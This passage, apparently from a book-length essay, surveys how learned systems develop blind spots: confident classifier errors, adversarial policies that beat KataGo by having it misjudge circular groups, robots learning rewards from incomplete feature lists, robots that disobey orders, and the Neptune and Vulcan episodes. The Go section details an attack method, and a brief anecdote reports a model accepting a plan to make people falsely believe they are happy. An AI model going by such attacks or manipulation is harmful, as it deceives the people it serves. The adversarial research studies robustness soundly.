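A classifier can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about every member of a particular group. Suppose it labels 1,000 photos "cat" with 90% confidence, and 100 of them actually show dogs. It is calibrated on these photos as a whole. But if 50 of the dogs are white and make up a recognisable group, a search that checks only that group finds 50 errors, ten times the 5 that 90% confidence implies. On the other 950 photos the classifier is right about 95% of the time, so its confidence there is slightly too low.

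Maurer and Bennette designed a search that rewards finding errors made with high confidence and spreads its checks across different kinds of cases. They compared it with the bandit method, a method by Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld that is also designed to cover varied cases, and checking the least certain predictions above 65% confidence. Each search could check 100 cases out of 1,000, and they repeated the comparison 1,000 times per dataset. On two text datasets, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 65% threshold, all four searches did about equally well. On the Amazon reviews and the photos of cats and dogs, where overconfidence extended to higher scores, the new search usually did best.

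On the photos, its typical ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit method, which did no better than checking the cases the classifier was least certain about. Lakkaraju and colleagues had reported that the bandit method clearly beat that simple strategy, but they used a different measure of success, and different animals were missing from their training photos. In Maurer and Bennette's experiment the missing animals were black cats, and the classifier was a neural network instead of a decision tree. The advantage of a clever search seems to depend on where the classifier is overconfident, which its user does not know in advance.

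Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) present a later method in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. They find the smallest alteration to each photo that changes the classifier's label, and compare its size with what is typical for photos of similar confidence. If it is much smaller, the classifier may be relying on a fragile feature, and a person checks that photo. They report that the search found errors at a higher rate than the classifiers' confidence scores predicted, even though they had first roughly calibrated those scores on separate data.

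Lakkaraju and colleagues, Maurer and Bennette compared their algorithms with other automatic searches, not with people searching freely for errors. A fair comparison with people would be hard, since a person can bring in new examples while an algorithm is limited to its pool. Several later projects combine the two approaches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* uses a program to learn simple rules that approximate a classifier's confident predictions, then challenges online workers to find exceptions to those rules. For the cat and dog classifier, one rule might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat". A worker who reads it will quickly think of a white dog, even without having seen the training photos.

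*What Should You Know?* has people describe what a scene classifier should have learned and what it has actually learned, and the differences point to its blind spots. The paper reports that this method finds confident errors more effectively and at lower cost than earlier methods. The ESCAPE system of Ahn and colleagues helps a developer test a suspicion she already has. For instance, she can mark patches of grass in a few photos, and the system will measure how strongly the classifier associates grass with dogs.

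## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge circular groups

The players in Beat the Machine found errors by giving a classifier new cases. In the board game Go, a program can create new cases by playing, because its moves help decide which positions its opponent will face. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to find weaknesses in KataGo this way. KataGo was the strongest Go program then available to the public, and the adversary found a weakness in it that a beginner could avoid.

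Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes all its stones. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture. At the end, each player scores a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they alone surround, so capturing a large group usually decides the game.

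KataGo, which David Wu created, combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. The network reads the board and produces a *policy*, which gives each possible move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, adds that position, and has the network evaluate it. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

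V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average value of the positions already examined after the move, n is the number of those positions, and P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined from the current point onward, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search similarly looks for the lowest value. Like the bandit rule that chose which photos to check, the formula favours moves that have done well or been examined rarely. But V and P both come from the network, so the search is slow to examine a threat that the network misses.

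KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its policy to match the moves that search rated highest, and its value estimate to predict the winner. Search effort is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network without search plays about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

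### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. When the adversary searched ahead, KataGo's network supplied KataGo's replies, so the adversary learned what worked against KataGo in particular. Because the adversary began by playing randomly, the researchers matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo, then with stronger ones, and finally with versions that searched more.

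The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It created positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed while behind on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost every game. They trained a new adversary against the altered program, and it learned to exploit a different weakness, which the original KataGo also had. Training the new adversary took at most 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

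| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Although the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, including one of the researchers, a novice. In more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was predicting that people would reply as KataGo does, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it win many more games.

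### A group that closes into a ring

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that players would normally consider dead, and KataGo's stones surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary gradually surrounded those stones, which now formed a closed ring with the adversary's stones both inside and outside it. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and the adversary eventually captured the whole ring.

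In games lost this way, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A person would have little trouble defending. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the player with the ring can capture the small group inside it first, because that group has few liberties and no way to defend itself.

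According to Wu, information travels through the network from stone to stone, and the network cannot detect when it has come back to a stone already counted. As a simplified example, suppose each stone in a line of 12 has one liberty of its own, and the network adds these up by passing a running total from left to right. The total stops at 12 at the end of the line. If the 12 stones form a ring, there is no end, so the total is 24 after two laps and 36 after three. A network that worked like this would treat a ring as very safe even when the ring was about to lose its last liberty.

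Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself matters by comparing pairs of boards that differed by one or two moved or recoloured stones. The change opened or closed the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in a few channels of layer 26, each of which is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Later training on ring positions also changed these channels. They showed no unusual difference when both boards contained a broken ring. This evidence links the error to closed rings but does not confirm Wu's account of how the error arises. Wang and colleagues also caution that its root cause may lie in another layer.

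More search helps, but slowly. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to save the game with about 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move with 500,000. But an adversary trained against more search learned to set traps that took longer to play out. On average, it made the capture 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion.

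### People turn the attack into a method

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited this weakness before. The adversary found it by playing an enormous number of games, but it produced only moves, so people had to work out what the winning games had in common.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the game records and worked out a plan. He would place a small group where the program would surround it, surround the program's ring in turn, and secure the capture before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes the same double encirclement. The exact moves differ from game to game, so the plan is more useful to a person than a memorised sequence.

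Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help. The research paper confirms the score and identifies the opponent as JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS and the strongest program available there at the time. According to a Financial Times passage reprinted by the American Go Association, Pelrine was one level below the top amateur ranking. An ordinary amateur of that strength could not expect such a result. He also won after giving the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

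Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although its search still predicted KataGo's replies. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand when it used 100,000 visits per move, and other people used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. People who knew the principle could adapt to programs that the adversary had never played.

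### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with circular groups. He spent hours preparing contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. After about five months, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by using circular groups.

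Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo. They also tried two other defences, one using repeated rounds of attack and defence and the other using a different kind of network. The table shows how often new attackers won.

| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's or the other program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
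| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

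*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which exploits the superko rule and doesn't need a circular group. KataGo makes a needless move that lets the attacker capture two stones. It then tries to capture a stone back, but superko forbids the move because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker can now rescue a group that had been dead. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

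Wu added positions from the gift attack and the December ring attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the old ring attacker's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. But the new ring attacker, which made a larger, longer ring than those KataGo had trained on, still won most of its games.

For the repeated defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the updated KataGo. In each defence round, 18% of games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits, the defended program usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. The ninth attacker, which the final defender had not trained against, still beat it often, even at high visit counts. The defence did make some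 attacks harder, since a separate attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's total training computation won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The third repair tested Wu's suspicion that the fault lay in KataGo's *convolutional* network, which processes the board by repeatedly combining information from nearby points. A *vision transformer* can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games, so it could not have copied the error from KataGo's network. With enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. But an attacker adapted to it used rings to win 78% of games. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

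The result rules out convolution as the only cause. *Beyond the Board* suggests that the cause may lie in the game's strategy or in self-play. Tseng and colleagues favour self-play as the explanation but leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another design would do better. They also cite a 2024 experiment by other researchers in which a network that mixed convolution and transformer layers was more robust to ring positions than a similar convolutional network, though still vulnerable.

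### Unable to represent rings, or never taught to judge them

KataGo's blind spot is learned if some setting of its parameters would let it judge rings correctly, and representational if none would. The counting proof cannot show which it is, because it does not identify the functions the network cannot represent. The rule for counting a ring's liberties is short: go round the ring, count each empty neighbouring point once, and stop on returning to the start. But only evidence about the network itself can show whether it can carry out that rule.

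The clearest evidence that the blind spot is learned would be a network of the same design that judges rings correctly. The repaired programs come close to providing this evidence, since more training made the same kinds of network win in situations where they used to lose. But a repaired program might win because it rarely builds rings, even if it still misjudges them. Wang and colleagues compare the problem to someone who dislikes mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it. The program might also judge the rings it trained on correctly without having a rule that works for others.

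A more direct experiment would test the network on fixed positions, with search turned off. Researchers could collect rings of many sizes and shapes, half of them safe and half about to be captured, and train a network of KataGo's design on some of them. If it kept getting the training positions wrong despite longer and more careful training, that would suggest a representational gap, as it did for the clock-arithmetic network. If it learned them and also judged new shapes and larger sizes correctly, the original blind spot came from training. If it learned the training positions but failed on new ones, the result would be ambiguous, and researchers could repeat the test with deeper networks. If the largest ring they judged correctly grew with the number of layers, that would suggest that the network needs more steps to follow a larger ring. Setting the parameters by hand to count liberties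 correctly would prove that the model class includes a correct count, even if training never finds it.

The evidence favours a learned blind spot, at least for the rings in each attack. The attacking programs use the same kind of convolutional network as KataGo, with only 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the KataGo network they first attacked, yet they can steer games towards a ring's capture. That doesn't prove that the small network judges rings well by itself, because the programs also use search and sometimes miss an available capture. The comparison was clearer in the earlier passing attack, where the adversary's network predicted the final result almost perfectly in positions where KataGo's was badly wrong. Wang and colleagues concluded that neural networks are not fundamentally unable to judge those positions, but they did not make the same claim about rings.

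Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned to judge rings. They are rare in normal games, and both sides of a self-play game share the same misjudgement. If neither side tries to capture a ring, it survives, and the result appears to confirm that it was safe. KataGo also used to misplay a complicated opening called the flying dagger, until Wu added many examples of it to the training data. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this weakness seemed to return in the vision transformer, whose training had not included those examples.

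Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent" circular shapes even after training on many examples. This fairly describes what the trained networks have learned, and a learned blind spot can evidently survive extensive training on relevant examples. But it does not rule out that other parameter settings could do better. The channels in layer 26 do respond differently to closed and broken rings, although that response may be part of the error rather than a correct way of recognising the shape.

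A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the first attack, wondered whether KataGo had one or two faults that training could remove or an endless supply of them. The later results fall somewhere in between. The gift attack was new, but most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People who know how to defend against one variation can defend against nearly all of them, whereas KataGo had to learn them separately. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a general defence, but over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

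## A robot whose list of human goals lacks the right one

The rules of Go define winning, so KataGo's blind spot affected only how well it pursued a goal it already had. A household robot has no such rules and must work out what people want from what they do. If its list of possible goals omits the one a person has in mind, the robot may misread her attempts to correct it.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

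Many robots describe goals with *features*, which are measurable properties of a movement, such as a cup's height above the table. The reward for a movement is a weighted sum of its features:

reward = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + …

The robot's designers choose the features, and the robot learns the weights. To learn them from a person's behaviour, it needs an assumption about how people act. The usual one is that people tend to choose actions with a high reward but sometimes make mistakes:

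probability of an action ∝ e^(β × reward)

If β is 0, the person acts at random. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best action. Any goal that depends on an unlisted feature is a representational blind spot.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that moves too close to a person. She pushes it away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

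Suppose, for example, that the robot considers two goals, keeping the cup low and keeping it high, and gives each a probability of one half. The person can push the arm down 10 cm, push it up 10 cm, push it away from herself, or leave it alone. Moving the arm 10 cm in the preferred direction earns 1 point, and moving it 10 cm the other way loses 1. Pushing the arm away also lowers it by 2 cm, which is worth 0.2 points if she wants the cup low and −0.2 if she wants it high.

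With β fixed at 3, the chance that she pushes the arm away is 7.9% if she wants the cup low and 2.5% if she wants it high. Both chances are small because someone who cared about height would push straight down or up. But the first is about three times the second, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of "low" to 76%. After five such pushes, it is 99.7%. The robot is now nearly certain of a false hypothesis because the alternative fits her pushes even worse, as happened to the gambler with the wrong coins.

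Robots that work in real time often use a simpler rule, which changes each weight directly:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature after the push − feature before it)

If α is 0.1 and the weight on height starts at 0, each 2 cm dip lowers the weight by 0.2. After five pushes the weight is −1, and the robot plans lower paths. The person's corrections caused this change, and she must now push the arm up to reverse it.

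### Estimating how well the list explains a person

Bobu and colleagues proposed estimating β together with the goal. In the example, suppose β can be either 0 or 3, with equal probability under each goal. If β is 0, each of the four actions has a 25% chance, so pushing the arm away is about three times as likely as when β is 3, even under the goal that better fits the push. After five such pushes, the robot assigns a 99.8% probability to β being 0 and only 50.1% to "low". If she had pushed straight down five times, the same calculation would have given a 99.8% probability that she wanted the cup low.

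Setting β to 0 works as a *catch-all hypothesis*, a "none of the above" under which every action is equally probable. This poorly describes a person who has a good reason to push the robot's arm away from her body, but it stops the robot from favouring either height.

The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut based on effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its listed features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. In their later version the formula is

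estimated β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose the person pushes with a force of 10 units sideways and 2 down, and only the downward part affects height. The squared size of this push is 104, whereas a push of 2 straight down would have had the same effect on height with a squared size of 4. The difference is 100. For a push of 10 down and 1 sideways it is only 1, so the estimate of β is a hundred times higher. The robot converts this estimate into a probability that a listed feature explains the push, and it reduces the change in its weights when that probability is low.

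To calibrate the conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to push a robot arm carrying a cup, each time to correct the cup's angle, the arm's distance from the table, or its distance from the person. They then analysed the pushes with different features on the robot's list. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the list included the feature the person had tried to correct, and close to 0 when it did not.

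They also tested the method during live learning, with 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's list included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants tried both the old rule, with β fixed, and the new one, without knowing how either worked.

The new rule produced movements significantly closer to the desired one when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two rules did about equally well when the feature was on the list. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the rule only helps the robot avoid learning the wrong lesson. The study was small, and ten of the participants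 had technical backgrounds.

### When a listed goal fits by accident

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole movement. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to the table. When they were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of them gave demonstrations that individually led to a high β for the right goal. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, a goal the robot lacked, the robot estimated a low β for every goal.

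The method failed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Other participants passed close to the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence. A single demonstration could also leave the robot unsure of a goal that was on its list. When asked to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately. One such demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, but all 12 together did.

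A low β can result from a missing feature or from a mistaken assumption about how people choose their actions, and the method cannot distinguish the two. Either problem is harder to detect when the list of features is longer, because some combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to rule out every combination.

Even a complete list of goals would not be enough if the robot misunderstood why people value things. A person may value one outcome only because it leads to another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small constructed example in which a learner partly confuses means with ends, and proves that even slight confusion can lead to severely misaligned behaviour.

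### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot detects that its list is incomplete, a person can help extend it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the *feature trace*, a lesson in which the person moves the robot so that the new feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to her body, she places the robot's arm next to herself and moves it away. Each position has a higher feature value than all later ones, so a trace of ten positions provides 45 comparisons. By default, the method also assumes that the feature is near 1 at the start and near 0 at the end, though the person can give other values. After learning the feature, the robot adds it to the list and revises its reward.

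The method assumes that the person knows what she was trying to correct, which is reasonable if she has just pushed the arm to correct it. She must also be able to demonstrate the feature by moving the arm, and the robot's sensors must record whatever the feature depends on. If the sensors do not record where she is, no trace can teach the robot to keep its distance from her. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person first teaches the features one at a time and then shows how to combine them.

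More recently, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) used spoken or written corrections to specify which features matter, and demonstrations to show how much weight each should have. A person who says "Keep the cup away from me" names the missing feature, whereas a push shows only which way the arm should move.

A robot can also have a learned blind spot, where the right feature is on its list but it has learned little about how much weight to give it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features by examining how much each one varies between demonstrations. If a person always carries the cup at nearly the same height but at widely varying distances from the laptop, the robot infers that the demonstrations specify height well and distance from the laptop poorly. The person may not care about the laptop,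 or may have found the distance hard to control. The robot therefore explains in words which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that address it. Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people using a real robot arm.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar signal to choose which pairs of movements a person should compare. It assumes the robot already has a set of candidate features, which may come from its designers, earlier learning, or a language model given a description of the task. A language model can suggest features the designers overlooked, but the robot still cannot ask about a feature missing from the combined set.

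Language models have changed how researchers see this problem. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who co-authored both papers with Bobu and later joined Google DeepMind, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards. Google's Gemini model can now identify the house of cards as something its owner probably cares about. Dragan is concerned that developers do not know how to get such knowledge reliably into the goal a system optimises. She describes a model that was asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked to answer yes or no and explain, but accepted it when asked for only yes or no. A system may therefore be able to represent something people value that its reward leaves out.

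### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

An incomplete reward can do more harm the further a robot pursues it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which a person values L attributes but the robot's reward includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. The robot gradually changes the world until its reward is as close as possible to the maximum.

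If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it is rewarded for.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they want the sum of the four amounts to be as high as possible. The squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and the system's reward counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. An incomplete reward can therefore be useful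 for a while, but the designers would have got the best result by stopping the system when the total reached 20.

The loss in this example is limited because lowering an attribute below 0 frees no more resources. With a different constraint there may be no limit. Suppose a person values the sum of two attributes, A and D, the robot's reward counts only A, and resources require that

e^A + e^D ≤ 2

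The best state for the person is A = D = 0. A can never exceed 0.693, but the robot can always get a little closer to that number by reducing D. When D is −5, A is 0.690 and the person's total is −4.3. Reducing D to −10 raises A by about 0.003, to 0.693, and lowers her total by about 5, to −9.3.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify exactly when this must happen. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the possible states that give the person at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then, for every u, any increasing reward that omits an attribute eventually drives her utility to u or below, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition. Without it, some incomplete reward can avoid unlimited harm. For instance, if the resource limit were instead A + D ≤ 0, the robot could keep raising A and lowering D by equal amounts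 forever without changing the person's total utility.

One remedy is for the robot to keep every attribute omitted from its reward constant, so that any increase in a suitable reward also benefits the person. But it would then have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to update the reward regularly. At each update she selects the J attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the gain in her utility from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommendation example, these are the attributes with the lowest amounts. Revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, but once all four amounts reach 5, the four sensitivities are equal and she should stop the system.

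Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates like these guarantee improvement until the highest J + 1 sensitivities are equal, under several conditions. The robot must not waste resources or stop her from changing its reward, and it must act slowly enough for her to update the reward before the sensitivities change too much. Without the condition on waste, the robot might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and in the worst case she would do best to switch it off immediately.

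The person must also know which attributes she values and see what is happening to them. Each reward can include only J attributes, but she chooses them from the full set. She also replaces the robot's reward directly, whereas the robot has to interpret a push using the features it already has. Human correction can make up for an incomplete list if it can change the list, or if the robot can treat a correction it can't explain as evidence that the list is wrong.

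### Obeying an order that the robot cannot explain

A robot without the right features can also make the opposite mistake, dismissing a good order as an error. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders, infers the person's preferences from them, and does what it estimates she would like best. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. For example, a self-driving car should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual control.

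The advantage can disappear when features are missing. Suppose the robot's only feature is height and it can carry a cup at ten different heights. It will rate either the highest or the lowest as best, unless it gives height a weight of 0, which makes all ten equally good. If the person orders a height in the middle because that path avoids her laptop, the robot has no reason to prefer it and treats the order as a mistake.

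Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and varied the number of features in the robot's model. Robots whose models lacked features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than they would have by always obeying. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than those with the correct list and still did better than they would have by always obeying. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. But Bobu and colleagues found that a longer list makes it harder to notice that a feature is still missing.

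An error about β did not harm the simpler kind of robot in this study, which chooses the weights that make the orders most probable. Changing β multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor, so its ranking of actions stays the same. This robot also obeys the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. If its features are right, it should therefore agree with nearly any order when it considers that order alone.

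Milli and colleagues turned this property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each action if that order had been the first. If it would have disobeyed too many, it concludes that its features are probably wrong and continues to obey. In simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did just as well. However, the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the robot assumed, and each decision was independent of the last.

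The test handles unexplained orders differently from the rule Bobu and colleagues evaluated. Their robot learns little from a push it cannot explain, so it returns to its original path, which may be the one the person was trying to change. A robot could instead leave its weights unchanged and still keep its arm where the person put it.

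## Scientists and the theories they had not conceived

A person who corrects a robot usually knows which goal it lacks, but scientists have nobody to tell them which explanation they lack. They compare the explanations that somebody has already proposed, and if the true one is missing, they can become confident in a false one, as the gambler did with her coins. In the nineteenth century, astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain each of two similar-looking anomalies, and only one of the planets existed.

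### Neptune and Vulcan

Uranus was discovered in 1781. In May 1782, according to the chapter *Le Verrier's Planet*, the French astronomer Lalande noticed that the planet was not quite following its predicted path. Placidus Fixlmillner calculated a new orbit in 1784, using old sightings from 1690 and 1756, but within four years his tables seemed to be failing too.

By the 1840s astronomers had several explanations for why Uranus was off course. *Game of Orbits* (2018) mentions that Newton's law of gravitation might be inaccurate so far from the Sun, or that a comet might have dragged the planet away. Urbain Le Verrier, a French mathematician, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and worked out where it had to be. On 18 September 1846 he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. In the letter, which *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021) reproduces, he claimed that only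 a new planet could account for the observations and that it could be in only one place. Galle and his assistant Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune five days later, about 52 arcminutes from the predicted position, less than twice the apparent width of the Moon.

Le Verrier then returned to Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, gradually moves around the Sun. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, puts the total movement at 574 arcseconds a century, most of which has known causes, chiefly the pull of the other planets. In 1859, Le Verrier found that about 38 arcseconds a century had no known cause. Simon Newcomb raised this figure to 42.95 in 1882, close to the modern value of 42.98 (Whitmore, 2026, *The Mercury Puzzle*). At that rate, the excess takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree.

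Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a belt of small bodies. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) describes him as unwilling to give up Newtonian gravity, and Chapman (2001), in *Le Verrier*, connects his confidence to his success with Neptune. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and calculated an orbit of 19 days and 17 hours for the new planet, Vulcan. The astronomer Emmanuel Liais said he had been studying the Sun from Brazil at the same moment, with a telescope twice as powerful, and had seen nothing.

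As more reports came in, Le Verrier adjusted the orbit to fit them and predicted further crossings of the Sun, which did not happen. During the eclipse of 1878, two experienced observers each reported unknown bodies near the Sun, but the positions they gave did not match. Whitmore calculates that a planet at a quarter of the Earth's distance from the Sun would need 0.09 Earth masses to produce Mercury's excess, and one closer in would need more. Anything that heavy should have been visible when it crossed the Sun. After photographing three eclipses between 1901 and 1908, astronomers from the Lick Observatory declared the search over.

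Albert Einstein explained the excess in 1915 with general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. The theory adds a small advance to each orbit:

advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 arcseconds a century at 415 orbits a century. For Uranus it gives about 0.002 arcseconds a century, which no nineteenth-century telescope could have detected.

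When a planet strays from its predicted path, the calculation may be missing some matter, the law of gravity may be wrong, or the data may be bad. Either of the first two could have produced the discrepancies that astronomers saw in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. An undiscovered planet, Neptune, explained those of Uranus, though some astronomers had suspected the law. Mercury's required a new law of gravity, though some had suspected another planet. In the twentieth century, astronomers searched for a "Planet X" to explain small remaining irregularities in the orbits of the outer planets, but the irregularities disappeared once a spacecraft had measured Neptune's mass accurately.

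Astronomers could imagine that Newton's law was slightly wrong. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce Mercury's excess precession if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but this turned out to conflict with the Moon's motion. Astronomers had not conceived of the theory that worked, general relativity. Einstein reached it while trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, and he used Mercury as a test. A draft theory of 1913 had accounted for only 18 arcseconds of the excess.

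### Stanford's argument from history

Thomas Aquinas remarked in the thirteenth century that the astronomy of his day might fit what people saw and still be false, since some other explanation, not yet known to anyone, might fit just as well. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this possibility into an argument about the scientific record. It has four premises:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory by elimination, because it does better than the rivals they have considered.
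2. Elimination is a reliable route to the truth only if the list of rivals includes all the serious ones.
3. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that fitted the evidence of the time about as well, and that later scientists accepted.
4. Today's scientists are not much better at thinking of every serious rival.

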